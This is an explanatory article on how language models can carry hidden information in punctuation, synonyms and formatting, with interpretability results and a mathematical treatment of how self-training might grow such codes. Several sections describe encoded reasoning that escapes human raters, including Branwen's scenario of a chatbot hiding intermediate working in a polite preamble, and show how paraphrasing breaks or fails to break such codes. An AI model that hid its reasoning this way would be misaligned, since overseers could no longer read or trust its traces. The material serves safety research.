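# Data smuggling in language models: hidden information in punctuation, synonyms and other choices of wording

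## What a text can carry besides its meaning

Data smuggling in language models means passing information through the wording of a text rather than its meaning. It is possible because a writer can word almost any statement in several ways. For example, a local newspaper might report, "On Monday the council approved budgets for roads, parks and schools." The reporter could have added a comma after "parks", replaced "approved" with "passed", or moved "on Monday" to the end without changing the news.

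A free choice is a place in a text where two or more wordings would convey the plain meaning equally well. The plain meaning is what a competent human reader takes from the text and what a faithful paraphrase keeps. The surface form is everything a faithful paraphrase may change, such as synonyms, commas, word order and layout.

Two people with an agreed code could use the newspaper line to send a number from 0 to 7. In their code, the missing comma, "approved" and the early "Monday" each stand for 0, and their alternatives stand for 1. The original line then stands for 000, and "The council passed budgets for roads, parks, and schools on Monday" stands for 111. The three choices give eight versions of the line, so it can carry any one of eight messages. Each further two-way choice doubles the number of possible messages, so a paragraph with ten such choices can carry any one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.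 Each doubling is one bit, so the newspaper line can carry 3 bits and the paragraph 10.

### How much a choice can carry

A language model makes choices like these all the time. Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, describe such a model as a program that takes some text and estimates what is likely to come next. It works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and it typically has about 100,000 of them to choose from. For every token *i* the model computes a score *l*ᵢ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

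p(i) = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position. If the model gives "approved" and "passed" a probability of one half each, the choice between them can carry 1 bit.

Most choices are less even than that. Entropy, H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), is the usual measure of how open a choice is, in bits. For two words with probabilities of 90% and 10%, it is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. The likely word is so common that seeing it gives a reader only 0.15 bits, while the unlikely word gives 3.32 bits but is rare. A model could send a full bit by writing the unlikely word half the time, but anyone who knew its habits and had enough text could notice the change. Some training methods also discourage such departures with a KL penalty. The choice can therefore carry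 about 0.47 bits while the model writes as it normally does.

Sometimes the context leaves almost no choice of next word. Norelli and Bronstein found that when a sentence about the Gallic wars reaches "Gaius Julius", the small open model Llama 3 8B gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95%.

The less predictable a text's wording is, the more hidden information it can carry. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model to measure this unpredictability in ordinary text and found an average of 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits. That agrees with Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly 1 bit per character of English. Text written by chatbots seems to be much more predictable. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) computed a "branching factor", the effective number of next tokens open to a model at each step, for models of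 the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The training that turns a raw next-word predictor into a helpful assistant cut this number by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits to 0.26. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) attributes the difficulty of hiding much information in modern models' text to their sharp probabilities.

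The room for hidden information is also spread unevenly through a text, which the averages don't show. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. The entropy was below 0.01 at about half of the positions and above 0.672 at only a fifth. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.672 is 0.97 bits, or nearly an even choice between two options. The most predictable tokens were word endings and fragments of code and formulas, and the least predictable were connectives and openers such as "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "suppose".

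That list shows why all of these figures are too high for the present purpose. A model that writes "since" where it might have written "because" has made a free choice. A model that writes "however" where it might have written "thus" has changed the argument. Entropy counts both. If *W* is the wording of a text and *M* its plain meaning, the total splits into two parts:

H(W) = H(M) + H(W | M)

Only the last term, the uncertainty about wording that remains once the meaning is settled, can carry extra information. None of the measurements above isolates this term, but it does not have to be large. If one token in fifty were a free choice between two equally likely options, a 1,000-token answer could carry 20 bits, enough to identify one message out of about a million.

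### What counts as a hidden signal

Writers can reveal information through their wording without meaning to. Suppose two reporters cover the council equally often. One writes "approved" nine times in ten and "passed" otherwise, and the other has the opposite habit. A reader who knows this and sees "approved" can be 90% sure that the first reporter wrote it. The reader's uncertainty about the author has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47, so that single word supplied 0.53 bits of information.

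The general definition follows the same pattern. Let *Z* be some fact, such as who wrote the text. The text contains a hidden signal about *Z* if

I(Z; W | M) = H(Z | M) − H(Z | M, W) > 0

The formula means that someone who already knows the plain meaning becomes less uncertain about *Z* by also seeing the exact wording. Conditioning on *M* rightly excludes anything the meaning itself reveals about *Z*. For example, if one reporter covered only budgets and the other only football, the topic would reveal the author, but the formula would not count that information because the topic is part of the meaning. The formula does not account for whether any actual reader could extract the signal, so some researchers prefer measures of "usable information" that depend on the reader.

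The formula requires the plain meaning, *M*, to be held fixed, but there is no agreed procedure for doing so. Few wordings are exactly equivalent. "Passed" suggests a formal vote slightly more than "approved" does, and putting "on Monday" early in a sentence gives the date some emphasis. Alex Ray's *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2022) offered "I'm hungry", "My stomach is grumbling" and "It's time for lunch" as ways of conveying roughly the same meaning. A commenter replied that the differences matter to people, who take them as cues to a speaker's mood and character. If that is right, some apparent differences in form are differences in meaning that readers absorb without remarking on them, and language leaves less free choice than a list of synonyms suggests.

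It is also unclear which meaning to hold fixed. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) sorts hidden channels by whether the signal is in the layout (extra spaces, headings in capitals), the wording ("employment" or "job", active or passive voice) or the content. For example, a summary of a loan application could carry a signal in its content by emphasising the applicant's strengths or weaknesses depending on nationality. This slanted selection of facts is not a hidden signal if *M* is the meaning of the summary, since anyone can read every fact in it. But it can be one if *M* is the meaning of the full application, which could be summarised in many other ways.

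In practice, researchers avoid defining *M*. They paraphrase the text, usually with another language model, and check whether its effect on a model survives. If the effect vanishes, it may have depended on surface form. *Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026) points out that paraphrasing or reformatting can destroy a hidden message and leave the apparent meaning alone, but it is difficult to do both at once. Anwar and colleagues planted six simple codes in summaries of loan applications, one of them "employment" for English applicants and "job" for Welsh ones, and then tried two paraphrasers. The gentle one preserved the content of 97% of the summaries they sampled, but a model that knew the employment/job code could still predict the loan decisions it revealed with 84% accuracy. The aggressive one broke the code but damaged the content of 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the code they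 carried. For example, "$11,457" became "more than $11,000", and a year's expenses became a month's. (A language model judged whether the content was preserved, so those percentages are approximate.) If an effect disappears after aggressive paraphrasing, it may have depended on the wording or on a fact that the paraphraser lost.

### Accident, training and intent

Discussions of hidden signals often run together three things that call for different evidence and, where they do harm, different remedies.

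The reporters' habits are an example of a correlation that nobody intended. Language models also have many habits, and any of them may correlate with some fact about the model, its instructions or the problem it is working on. Such a correlation can be real and still have no effect if no reader uses it.

A quirk of wording becomes a code when training keeps it because it helps the system. Ray sketched how this could happen. A system reasons in writing over several steps, and its designers add the successful attempts to its training set, including any quirks of wording they happen to contain. If a quirk helps a later step reach the right answer, further rounds of training can strengthen it. Ray said that this is not the same as deception and requires nothing like a theory of mind. Ray offered the idea as a conjecture and outlined an experiment to test it.

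Steganography in the strict sense is deliberate: someone hides a message inside an innocent-looking carrier so that its presence goes unnoticed. The textbook case, which Gustavus Simmons introduced in 1984, has two prisoners planning an escape in letters that a warden reads. The craft has a large literature. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, cover 148 methods for text alone. The older ones alter an existing document by changing its spacing, swapping British for American spellings, substituting synonyms or recasting sentences. They carry little, because only some words and sentences have a suitable substitute. Newer methods let a language model write the carrier from scratch and use the secret message to steer the choice of each token. (A watermark can use similar machinery, but its purpose is to show where a text came from, and its existence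 may be public.)

Several of the newer schemes leave the model's probabilities unchanged, so texts with and without a message are statistically identical. Inspecting the text alone therefore cannot reveal that a message is present. But these schemes need an outside program to control the sampling, and a sender and receiver who share a key and usually the same model. They do not show that a model could work out such a scheme unaided.

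A statistical link between a text's wording and some fact shows only a correlation. Calling the link a trained code also requires evidence that it developed because it was useful, for instance from comparing a training run in which it could help with one in which it could not. Showing intent requires further evidence, such as a plan or an agreed scheme. Many striking claims about secret languages between models rest only on correlations.

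### Two ways a signal can have an effect

A hidden signal can affect a model that reads it. The model computes the probabilities for its next token from the tokens in its context, so a different comma or synonym there may shift those probabilities. The model itself doesn't change, and the effect ends when the text is removed from the context. A model's own earlier words can affect it in the same way, since every model reads them as it writes a reasoning trace, the intermediate text before its final answer.

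The other route is training, which has a lasting effect on the model. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in a text. The algorithm does not distinguish between content and style. If the text has "passed" where "approved" would also fit, the adjustment favours "passed" by the same rule that makes the model better at naming the capital of France.

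Training can also pick up patterns that are too faint to see in any one document. Suppose a writer chooses the rarer of two words 12% of the time, while most writers choose it 10% of the time. In ten choices, nobody could tell the difference. In 10,000 choices, the expected counts are 1,200 and 1,000, and chance would typically move either by only about 30.

Much of the research concerns fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Often another model, called the teacher, writes these examples, and the model trained on them is called the student. When the teacher and student are copies of the same model, the examples are called self-generated data.

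Language models are now routinely trained on text they generated themselves. In the reinforcement learning that Wang and colleagues studied, a Qwen3 model wrote answers of up to 20,000 tokens to problems with known solutions, a program checked the results, and training made the successful answers more probable and the failures less so. Apart from the problems and their solutions, the model wrote everything it learned from. For the 8-billion-parameter model, updating on only the fifth of the tokens with the highest entropy, where the model was least certain what to write next, worked about as well as updating on all of them. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it worked better. Those tokens are mostly at points where the reasoning can go in different directions, but free choices of wording also have high entropy, and the method can't distinguish the two.

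Anwar and colleagues deliberately taught a model a code using text it had generated itself. They told a Qwen3 model to follow the employment/job rule, collected the summaries it wrote, deleted the rule from the instructions and fine-tuned the model on the summaries paired with the edited instructions. The model learned to follow the rule from these examples alone.

### A name that has not settled

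"Data smuggling" is not an established term for information carried by choices of wording. In computer security, it already means carrying data in characters that do not show on the screen, as in *Sneaky Bits*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red. Most of the relevant research uses other names, including steganography and encoded reasoning. Steganography is the oldest term, and many researchers now extend it to signals that nobody planned. Encoded reasoning is reasoning that a model carries in the surface form of its trace, where someone reading for the plain meaning misses it. Anwar and colleagues treat "steganographic reasoning" as a synonym for encoded reasoning.

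In subliminal learning, the newest of the three, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait, such as naming the owl as its favourite animal, from text unrelated to that trait. *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, calls the label somewhat misleading, since psychologists use "subliminal" for stimuli that a person could interpret normally but that fall below the threshold of conscious perception. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Subliminal Learning in AIs* (2025) thought the phenomenon was just "very convoluted steganography", with the model shared by teacher and student as the key. The shared model does work like a key, but steganography in the strict sense also needs a sender who means to hide something.

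## How punctuation and formatting change a model's processing

The comma after "parks" in the newspaper line about the council can carry a bit, but that bit has no effect unless the comma changes something in the model that reads it. Some researchers have looked for such changes by examining and altering the numbers inside a model, and others by checking whether its answers change.

For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets one token's activations take in information from other tokens. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares this with the way a reader works out the meaning of a word from the words around it. In most current language models, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In "roads, parks, and schools", the activations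 at the second comma can therefore reflect "parks" but not "schools". Later tokens can then draw on the comma as well as the words.

### Punctuation as storage

Models do use commas in this way. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for where models represent whether a text is positive or negative. They found that a single pattern in the activations, which they called a direction, captured most of this information, ranging from positive at one end to negative at the other. They could delete only this pattern at chosen tokens, which removed much of the sentiment information there and left the rest of the activations unchanged.

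They tried this on Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, using one-sentence film reviews. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. Deleting the sentiment direction at every token cut accuracy to 62%. Deleting it only at the commas cut accuracy to 82%, nearly half as large a drop, even though they hadn't selected reviews for where the commas fell. Deleting random directions at every token had almost no effect.

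In a second experiment, the model read stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and then predicted how one of the two would feel about a gala. The researchers replaced some activations with those from a story in which the preferences were reversed. They froze the attention pattern so that the model could not compensate by attending to other tokens. Replacing the activations at the words before each comma reduced the model's lean towards the right answer by 38%, and replacing only those at the commas reduced it by 37%. Punctuation mattered more when irrelevant text followed it. In a version with full stops, the activations at the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of those at the phrase before it when no irrelevant text followed, and 1.15 times when 22 irrelevant tokens followed.

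The activations at punctuation can hold more than sentiment. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to rebuild the preceding text from the activations at a single token. Across several families of models, it worked best on punctuation and determiners such as "the", while nouns were among the worst. The researchers then deleted punctuation and determiners from the questions in two tests: MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and BABILong-4k, which hides facts in long passages of irrelevant text. They used four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

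| Deleted from the text | Loss of accuracy on MMLU (points) | Loss of accuracy on BABILong-4k (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All punctuation | 0.7 to 1.4 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
| Articles | 0.6 to 1.5 | −0.1 to 3.4 |
| Common function words | 3.0 to 6.5 | 4.0 to 8.6 |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 1.6 to 3.1 | 2.8 to 6.1 |

These losses are weaker evidence of storage than the sentiment experiments. Deleting "in" or "on" can change what a sentence means, and text without punctuation is unlike most of what a model saw in training, which could lower its accuracy whether or not it stores information in punctuation. The researchers also deleted all punctuation together, so the table has no separate figure for commas.

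Models also differ in how much they rely on punctuation. For *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models on logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set activations to zero, one layer at a time. The activations at full stops and question marks counted as necessary in a layer if the model failed without them, and as sufficient if it succeeded with only them. They were both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, one of the 24 layers of a DeepSeek model and none of Gemma's. The question mark probably inflates the result for GPT-2, because it comes at the end of the prompt, where such a model normally computes its answer.

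A further test avoided that problem. The researchers took the activations at the full stop after a sentence such as "Ben is purple" and put them at the full stop after "Dave is nice" in another prompt. If the full stop held a summary of its sentence, the model should answer as if it had read about Ben. At the fourth layer, the DeepSeek model did so about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at most other layers. The swap had almost no effect on Gemma. It isn't clear why the results differ, because the three models vary in size, design and training. For the same reason, a finding about commas in Pythia may not hold for a much larger model.

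### How much formatting changes the answers

The best-known measurements of models' sensitivity to formatting come from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which varied only the separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering in prompts for 53 classification tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst was 7.5 percentage points. Gaps reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points across 320 formats, with a maximum of 56. A format that suited one model often did not suit another.

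The same researchers also tested whether a prompt's format could be identified from the activations of LLaMA-2-7B. They recorded the 4,096 activations in the model's last layer just before it began its answer, and trained a simple classifier on them. For each of 31 tasks, the classifier identified which of ten formats the prompt had used with at least 98% accuracy. The format therefore clearly affects the model's activations, whether or not it changes the answer.

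Changing one character in a prompt can change a model's accuracy. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a few worked examples before each MMLU question and tried 30 different characters as the separator between examples. The gap between the best and worst separators was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?", but its average was 69%, so most separators lowered its accuracy far less than "?" did. On a simpler task, looking up entries in a dictionary, good separators increased the model's attention to the tokens it needed. *SepSeq* (2026) found a related effect in long sequences of numbers, where separators drew more attention than ordinary delimiters and reduced later tokens' attention to the segment before the separator.

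Some of these gaps may come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring rules often mark a correct answer as wrong because it is in an unexpected form. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On one science test, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 with the usual scoring, but only 0.005 when another language model judged the answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly reports that, in 140,000 responses from four models, differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether software could parse the answer.

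This is a good objection to the claim that formatting changes how much a model knows. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that formatting changes what a model writes, which is all a hidden signal needs. An answer that fails to parse under one template and parses under another is itself an effect of the template. And stable averages can conceal changes in individual answers. When Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions, the verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of them. For the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, even though the models always chose their most probable token and so added no deliberate randomness. (The templates varied the wording of the instructions as well as the layout.)

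Newer commercial models seem less sensitive to minor changes in layout. For *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) padded multiple-choice questions with extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks. On average across six tests, the worst padding lowered GPT-5's score by 0.8 points, Claude Opus 4.5's by 1.9 and Llama-3.1-8B's by 21.6. Changes to the words themselves, such as typos and split words, still lowered the two commercial models' scores by 9.3 and 6.5 points, about as much as they lowered the open models' scores. But typos are errors, so these figures overstate the effect of free choices. When Claude Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, the average loss from three such changes fell only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

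Large gaps can reappear in very long texts. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same invented facts as plain text, prose, a table and markdown (a simple notation for headings and bullet points). Up to roughly 64,000 tokens, every model recalled at least 98% of the facts it was asked about, whatever the format. Closer to the models' length limits, accuracy varied by format, but no format was always best. At about 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% of questions correctly from plain text and between 82% and 87% from the other formats. At about 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain text, at 87%, and scored only 67% with markdown or prose. Part of that gap came from the model declining to answer, and each figure is based on only 20 questions asked three times.

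These experiments use different tasks and formats, so they do not show a clear trend from 2023 to 2026. The swings have probably shrunk for short prompts and strong models, but they have not disappeared. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes sensitivity to phrasing as a well-documented problem and reviews ways to reduce it during and after training.

### What style reveals about a writer

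Real writers have habits like those of the two reporters who preferred "approved" and "passed". In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used small words to distinguish Alexander Hamilton's essays from James Madison's in the Federalist Papers, a set of 18th-century American political essays. Hamilton's use of "upon" helped to tell them apart.

Language models can identify the author of a very short text. For *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) fine-tuned models to name the author of single sentences of 20 to 50 words from novels by 27 writers. The two largest models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 XL, were right more than half the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. On novels not used in fine-tuning, they still did about 6.5 times as well as chance. Tests with altered sentences suggested that punctuation and capital letters helped the model recognise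 authors but not genres.

Memory explains some of this success. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B could name the author of a third of the sentences, including 88% of those by Charles Dickens, probably because it had been trained on the novels. The models were also fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples. The experiment shows that a sentence can contain usable information about its author, but not that a model processing the sentence for another purpose would detect or use that information.

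### What travels with the text

None of this means that a comma can carry a stored summary from one model to another. The summary that Tigges and colleagues found exists only in the activations of the model reading the text. If someone copies the text into another model, the comma arrives as the same token as any other comma, and the second model computes its own activations there. In symbols, the activations at position *t* are

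h_t = f(x₁, …, x_t; θ)

where *x*₁ to *x_t* are the tokens up to and including the comma and *θ* stands for the model's weights. Anyone with those tokens and weights can recompute *h_t*, apart from small rounding differences. The activations may put information in a more convenient form, but they add nothing to what the tokens and weights already determine.

Suppose a model with an instruction to favour a certain film studio writes a review. As it writes, its activations at the review's commas may contain information about the instruction, because the instruction comes earlier in the context. If a second model then reads the review without the instruction, it computes its activations at those commas from the review alone, so the instruction can affect it only through the words and punctuation the first model chose. If the instruction made an optional comma more likely, the comma's presence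 is evidence of the instruction. But the choice of whether to include that comma can carry at most 1 bit, while the activations at the comma may consist of thousands of numbers in every layer.

The same limit applies when the review becomes training data. The training file contains tokens, and the student computes its own activations from them. Researchers can also add activations to a model directly, as they do with steering vectors, but that requires access to the model's internals and bypasses the text. Information stored at commas matters while a single model works through a long document or its own reasoning trace, since later tokens can use it. But a comma can carry new information to another model only if the writer's decision to put it there depended on something that the rest of the text does not reveal.

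## The argument that self-training could turn commas into signals

In 2022, Alex Ray conjectured that ordinary training might unintentionally tie a model's commas to a fact that the rest of its text does not reveal. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* describes a system that reasons in several written steps and sees a useful fact at the first step, such as a hint about the answer to a quiz question. The software then removes the hint, and the system has to answer from its own notes. If the wording of the notes varied with the hint, the system could guess better than the plain meaning of the notes would allow.

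The argument's first premise is that language leaves free choices, which is hardly in doubt. The second is that some of those choices already correlate with the hint by chance. This is plausible because the hint is in the model's context, and changing it will almost always shift the odds of an optional comma at least slightly. The third is that the comma shifts the later guess. The experiments on separators and spacing show that such small changes can affect a model's answers.

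The third premise is that developers keep the successful outputs and train on them. Much current training does something similar. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers as the dominant way to improve models' reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this optimises reasoning traces largely for one thing, a correct final answer. (Training on a judge's scores could select quirks of wording in the same way.)

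Ray concluded that the helpful correlations would grow until the notes carried information that people could not see. Training also strengthens the useless quirks in every successful text. But a useful quirk appears more often in successes than in failures, so it should become more common over many rounds, while the useless ones vary at random.

### A comma that starts at 52%

A small example shows how fast this could happen. A writer sees a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and writes a sentence with an optional comma. By chance, the comma matches the bit (present for 1, absent for 0) 52% of the time. A reader then sees only the sentence and has to guess the bit. The reader's guess matches the comma in the same way 52% of the time, also by chance.

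The guess is right if the comma matches and the reader follows it, which happens in 0.52 × 0.52 = 27.04% of cases. It is also right if the comma doesn't match and the reader goes against it, which happens in 0.48 × 0.48 = 23.04% of cases. The pair succeeds 50.08% of the time, barely better than chance. But the comma matched in 27.04 of every 50.08 successes, or 54%, and the reader followed it in the same 54%. If the developers discard the failures and retrain both models to imitate the successes, both habits rise from 52% to 54%.

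If *p* is the share of matches, each round replaces the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) with their square:

p′/(1 − p′) = (p/(1 − p))²

| Rounds of retraining | Comma matches the bit | Reader guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 54% | 50.3% |
| 2 | 58% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 65% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 78% | 66.0% |
| 5 | 93% | 86.7% |
| 6 | 99% | 98.8% |

Someone watching only the success rate would notice little for the first three rounds. The direction of the code is arbitrary. If both habits started at 48%, the pair would end up with the opposite code, in which a comma means 0, and it would work just as well. If the writer started at 52% and the reader at 48%, the two habits would cancel out in one round. If both started at exactly 50%, the odds would stay at 1, because 1 squared is 1, and neither habit would change.

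That last case depends on treating every round as an exact average. In a real process, chance would break the tie. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) proved this in *Learning to signal* for a similar game with two states and two signals. A sender sees the state and picks a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and guesses the state. The sender has an urn for each state, and the receiver has one for each signal. Each chooses by drawing a ball from the matching urn, and after every correct guess both add another ball of the colour they drew to that urn. The urns start with one ball of each colour, so the signals have no meaning at first. A balance in which the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal is possible but unstable, and with probability 1 their success rate approaches 100%. Each of the two possible codes is equally likely to emerge.

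Larger codes are less certain to work. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) studied the same kind of learning with any number of states and signals, and proved that it can settle permanently on an imperfect code, in which one state has several signals while other states share one. With three of each, for instance, the players might use two signals for the first state and the third for both of the others, and would then guess right only two times in three.

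The 52% example also leaves out much that would slow or stop the growth. A real answer's success seldom depends entirely on one guess. Suppose a wrong guess spoils the answer only one time in ten, so the developers keep all the outputs with right guesses and 90% of those with wrong ones. One round would then raise the match from 52% to only 52.1%, and the two-point lean would take about 14 rounds to double.

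Sampling noise could easily hide such a small gain. In a training set of 500 examples, chance typically moves a 50% habit by about 2 percentage points in either direction. Noise can create the initial lean and can also erase it in the next round. The example avoids this problem by assuming unlimited data and models that imitate it perfectly.

The argument also assumes that the reader already responds to the same comma that the writer varies. A page of text has many free choices, and the reader's guess may depend on all of them and on the content. Training has to find the one choice that the writer varies and the reader responds to, and this may be harder than strengthening both habits afterwards.

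### From one comma to a code

The essayist Gwern Branwen describes a more ambitious version of the argument, in which the model has a reason not to write its reasoning openly. Human raters reward a chatbot for short, correct answers. But a hard question, such as a long multiplication, may need more computation steps than the model can do before it writes a short answer. The model then has to guess between, say, two candidates.

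Suppose that an "a" in the chatbot's opening words arbitrarily makes the lower candidate slightly more probable, and an "an" does the same for the higher one. The chatbot happens to write "a", then the lower candidate, and is right. Training makes both choices more probable. Later, its use of commas also becomes a signal, so the opening words can distinguish four candidates instead of two. In Branwen's story, this continues until a polite preamble encodes about 25 bits of intermediate working. The raters never see that working, and they approve because the answer is short and correct.

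The mechanism is possible in principle. A model's activations can pass intermediate results to later tokens, as the experiments on punctuation showed, but only from lower layers to higher ones. A written token enters at the bottom layer again, so later computation can build on any information recorded in the wording. But 25 bits distinguish more than 33 million messages, and self-training would need luck to develop the long series of compatible habits required. Steady progress is less likely given the earlier result that larger codes can get stuck.

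The way reinforcement learning seems to work in practice also supports the small version of the argument more than the large one. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) describes how it often concentrates probability on solutions the model can already produce, which is called sharpening. Raising a success rate from 90% to 100% adds as much reward as raising it from almost zero to 10%, and is often much easier, because the second may require a new strategy. Sharpening could therefore strengthen a comma that already tends to carry the right signal, but not a 25-bit code that the model almost never writes.

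Branwen also expected later models to learn a code that an earlier model had developed. If people post the earlier model's answers online and developers train later models on them, the training data will include answers that are hard to predict from the question but easier to predict from the commas. Ordinary next-token training would then reward the later models for learning the code, even if they did not share the original model's quirks. This prediction assumes that a code already exists, so it does not help to show that one would arise.

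Patterns of wording might also persist without any training. The researcher Alexandre Variengien pointed out that a language model tends to continue the patterns in its prompt. If the prompt is a story with vertical bars between the words, for example, GPT-3 continues it with bars too. With about 100 tokens of such text to copy from, it kept this up for more than 1,000 tokens. Variengien called such patterns "gliders", after the shapes that travel across a grid of cells in the Game of Life, a mathematical model that repeatedly updates the cells by simple rules.

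Readers might not notice some gliders, such as a habit of putting a comma in the sentence after any sentence that mentions a cat. If people publish text with such a pattern and other models later read it, the pattern could spread. Like an epidemic, it would grow if each appearance led on average to more than one further appearance, and variants that models copied more reliably would come to dominate. This selection would act on the text, without changing the models' weights.

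Variengien presented this as a rough and highly speculative idea. It is easy to observe models copying visible patterns, but it is unclear whether invisible ones would survive human editing or could hold enough information to do anything beyond getting copied.

### What the KL penalty counts

Ray's training loop included a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to a reference, usually an earlier version of the same model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the penalty for the token *y* at position *t* as approximately

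β (log π(yₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ))

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference give to that token in its context, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the tokens the trained model might write, the part in brackets is the KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.69 nats.

Ray expected the penalty to push hidden information into free choices of wording, where it would add nothing to the penalty. A commenter on Ray's post replied that KL divergence is zero only if the two models give exactly the same probabilities. If the reference gives "My stomach is grumbling" and "I could use a snack" the same probability, a model that always writes the first is penalized, even though the two mean much the same. Ray agreed that any change in the probabilities counts, but defended the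 narrower claim that hiding information adds least to the penalty where the reference is most uncertain, and that the extra divergence would be hard to distinguish from the divergence that comes with getting better at the task.

A short calculation shows that each of them was partly right. Suppose the reference model writes an optional comma half the time, whatever the hidden bit is, while the trained model always writes it for 1 and never for 0. For either bit, the trained model gives probability 1 to a choice that the reference model gave probability ½, so the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The penalty therefore does count the code, but someone who reads many of these texts without knowing the bits will find the comma in half of them, as before.

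The penalty is larger for an uneven choice. If the reference uses one word 90% of the time and another 10%, tying the choice to the bit adds a penalty of log(1/0.9) = 0.11 nats when the bit selects the common word and log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats when it selects the rare one, for an average of 1.20 nats. Here an observer could notice the change, because the rare word now appears half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

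Both results follow from one identity. If *B* is the hidden bit, *C* is the choice of wording and the reference makes that choice without regard to *B*, then

average divergence = I(B; C) + KL(overall habit ‖ reference habit)

The first term is the information that the wording carries about the bit. The second is the change that an observer could detect without knowing the bit. The terms are 0.69 and 0 nats for the even choice, and 0.69 and 0.51 nats for the uneven one. The penalty for hiding information is therefore always at least as many nats as the information hidden, so the commenter was right that no wording avoids it. Ray was right that the penalty is smallest where the model is uncertain which wording to use, because the second term can be zero there.

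Whether the penalty stops a code from growing depends on β. Matrenok and colleagues give the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty, which multiplies the reference's probability for each output by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a right guess earns 1 and a wrong guess 0. If the reader follows the comma 52% of the time, a matching comma earns 0.52 on average and a mismatched one earns 0.48. Under the best policy, the writer's odds of matching are then exp(0.04/β). At β = 0.1 the writer would match 60% of the time, and if the reader then adjusts in the same way, the code grows quickly. At β = 1 the writer would match 51% of the time, and the lean fades as the two take turns adjusting. In this toy game, the code grows only if β is below 0.5.

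A strong enough penalty can therefore prevent the effect, but it also limits legitimate learning. *A Comedy of Estimators* calls KL penalties ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models, while Matrenok and colleagues note that some recent methods for training on checkable answers drop the penalty to allow larger changes.

The commenter suggested comparing the trained model with the reference token by token, to see whether their predictions differed on odd points of grammar or on ideas relevant to the task. The developers could also penalise changes in punctuation, common function words and synonyms more heavily. Ray liked the idea of an extra penalty but doubted the comparison, because training on a task changes all of a model's predictions to some degree. It would be easier to compare the comma rate in texts written with a 0 and texts written with a 1, but the developers would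 need to know which hidden fact to sort by.

### Why not state the fact openly?

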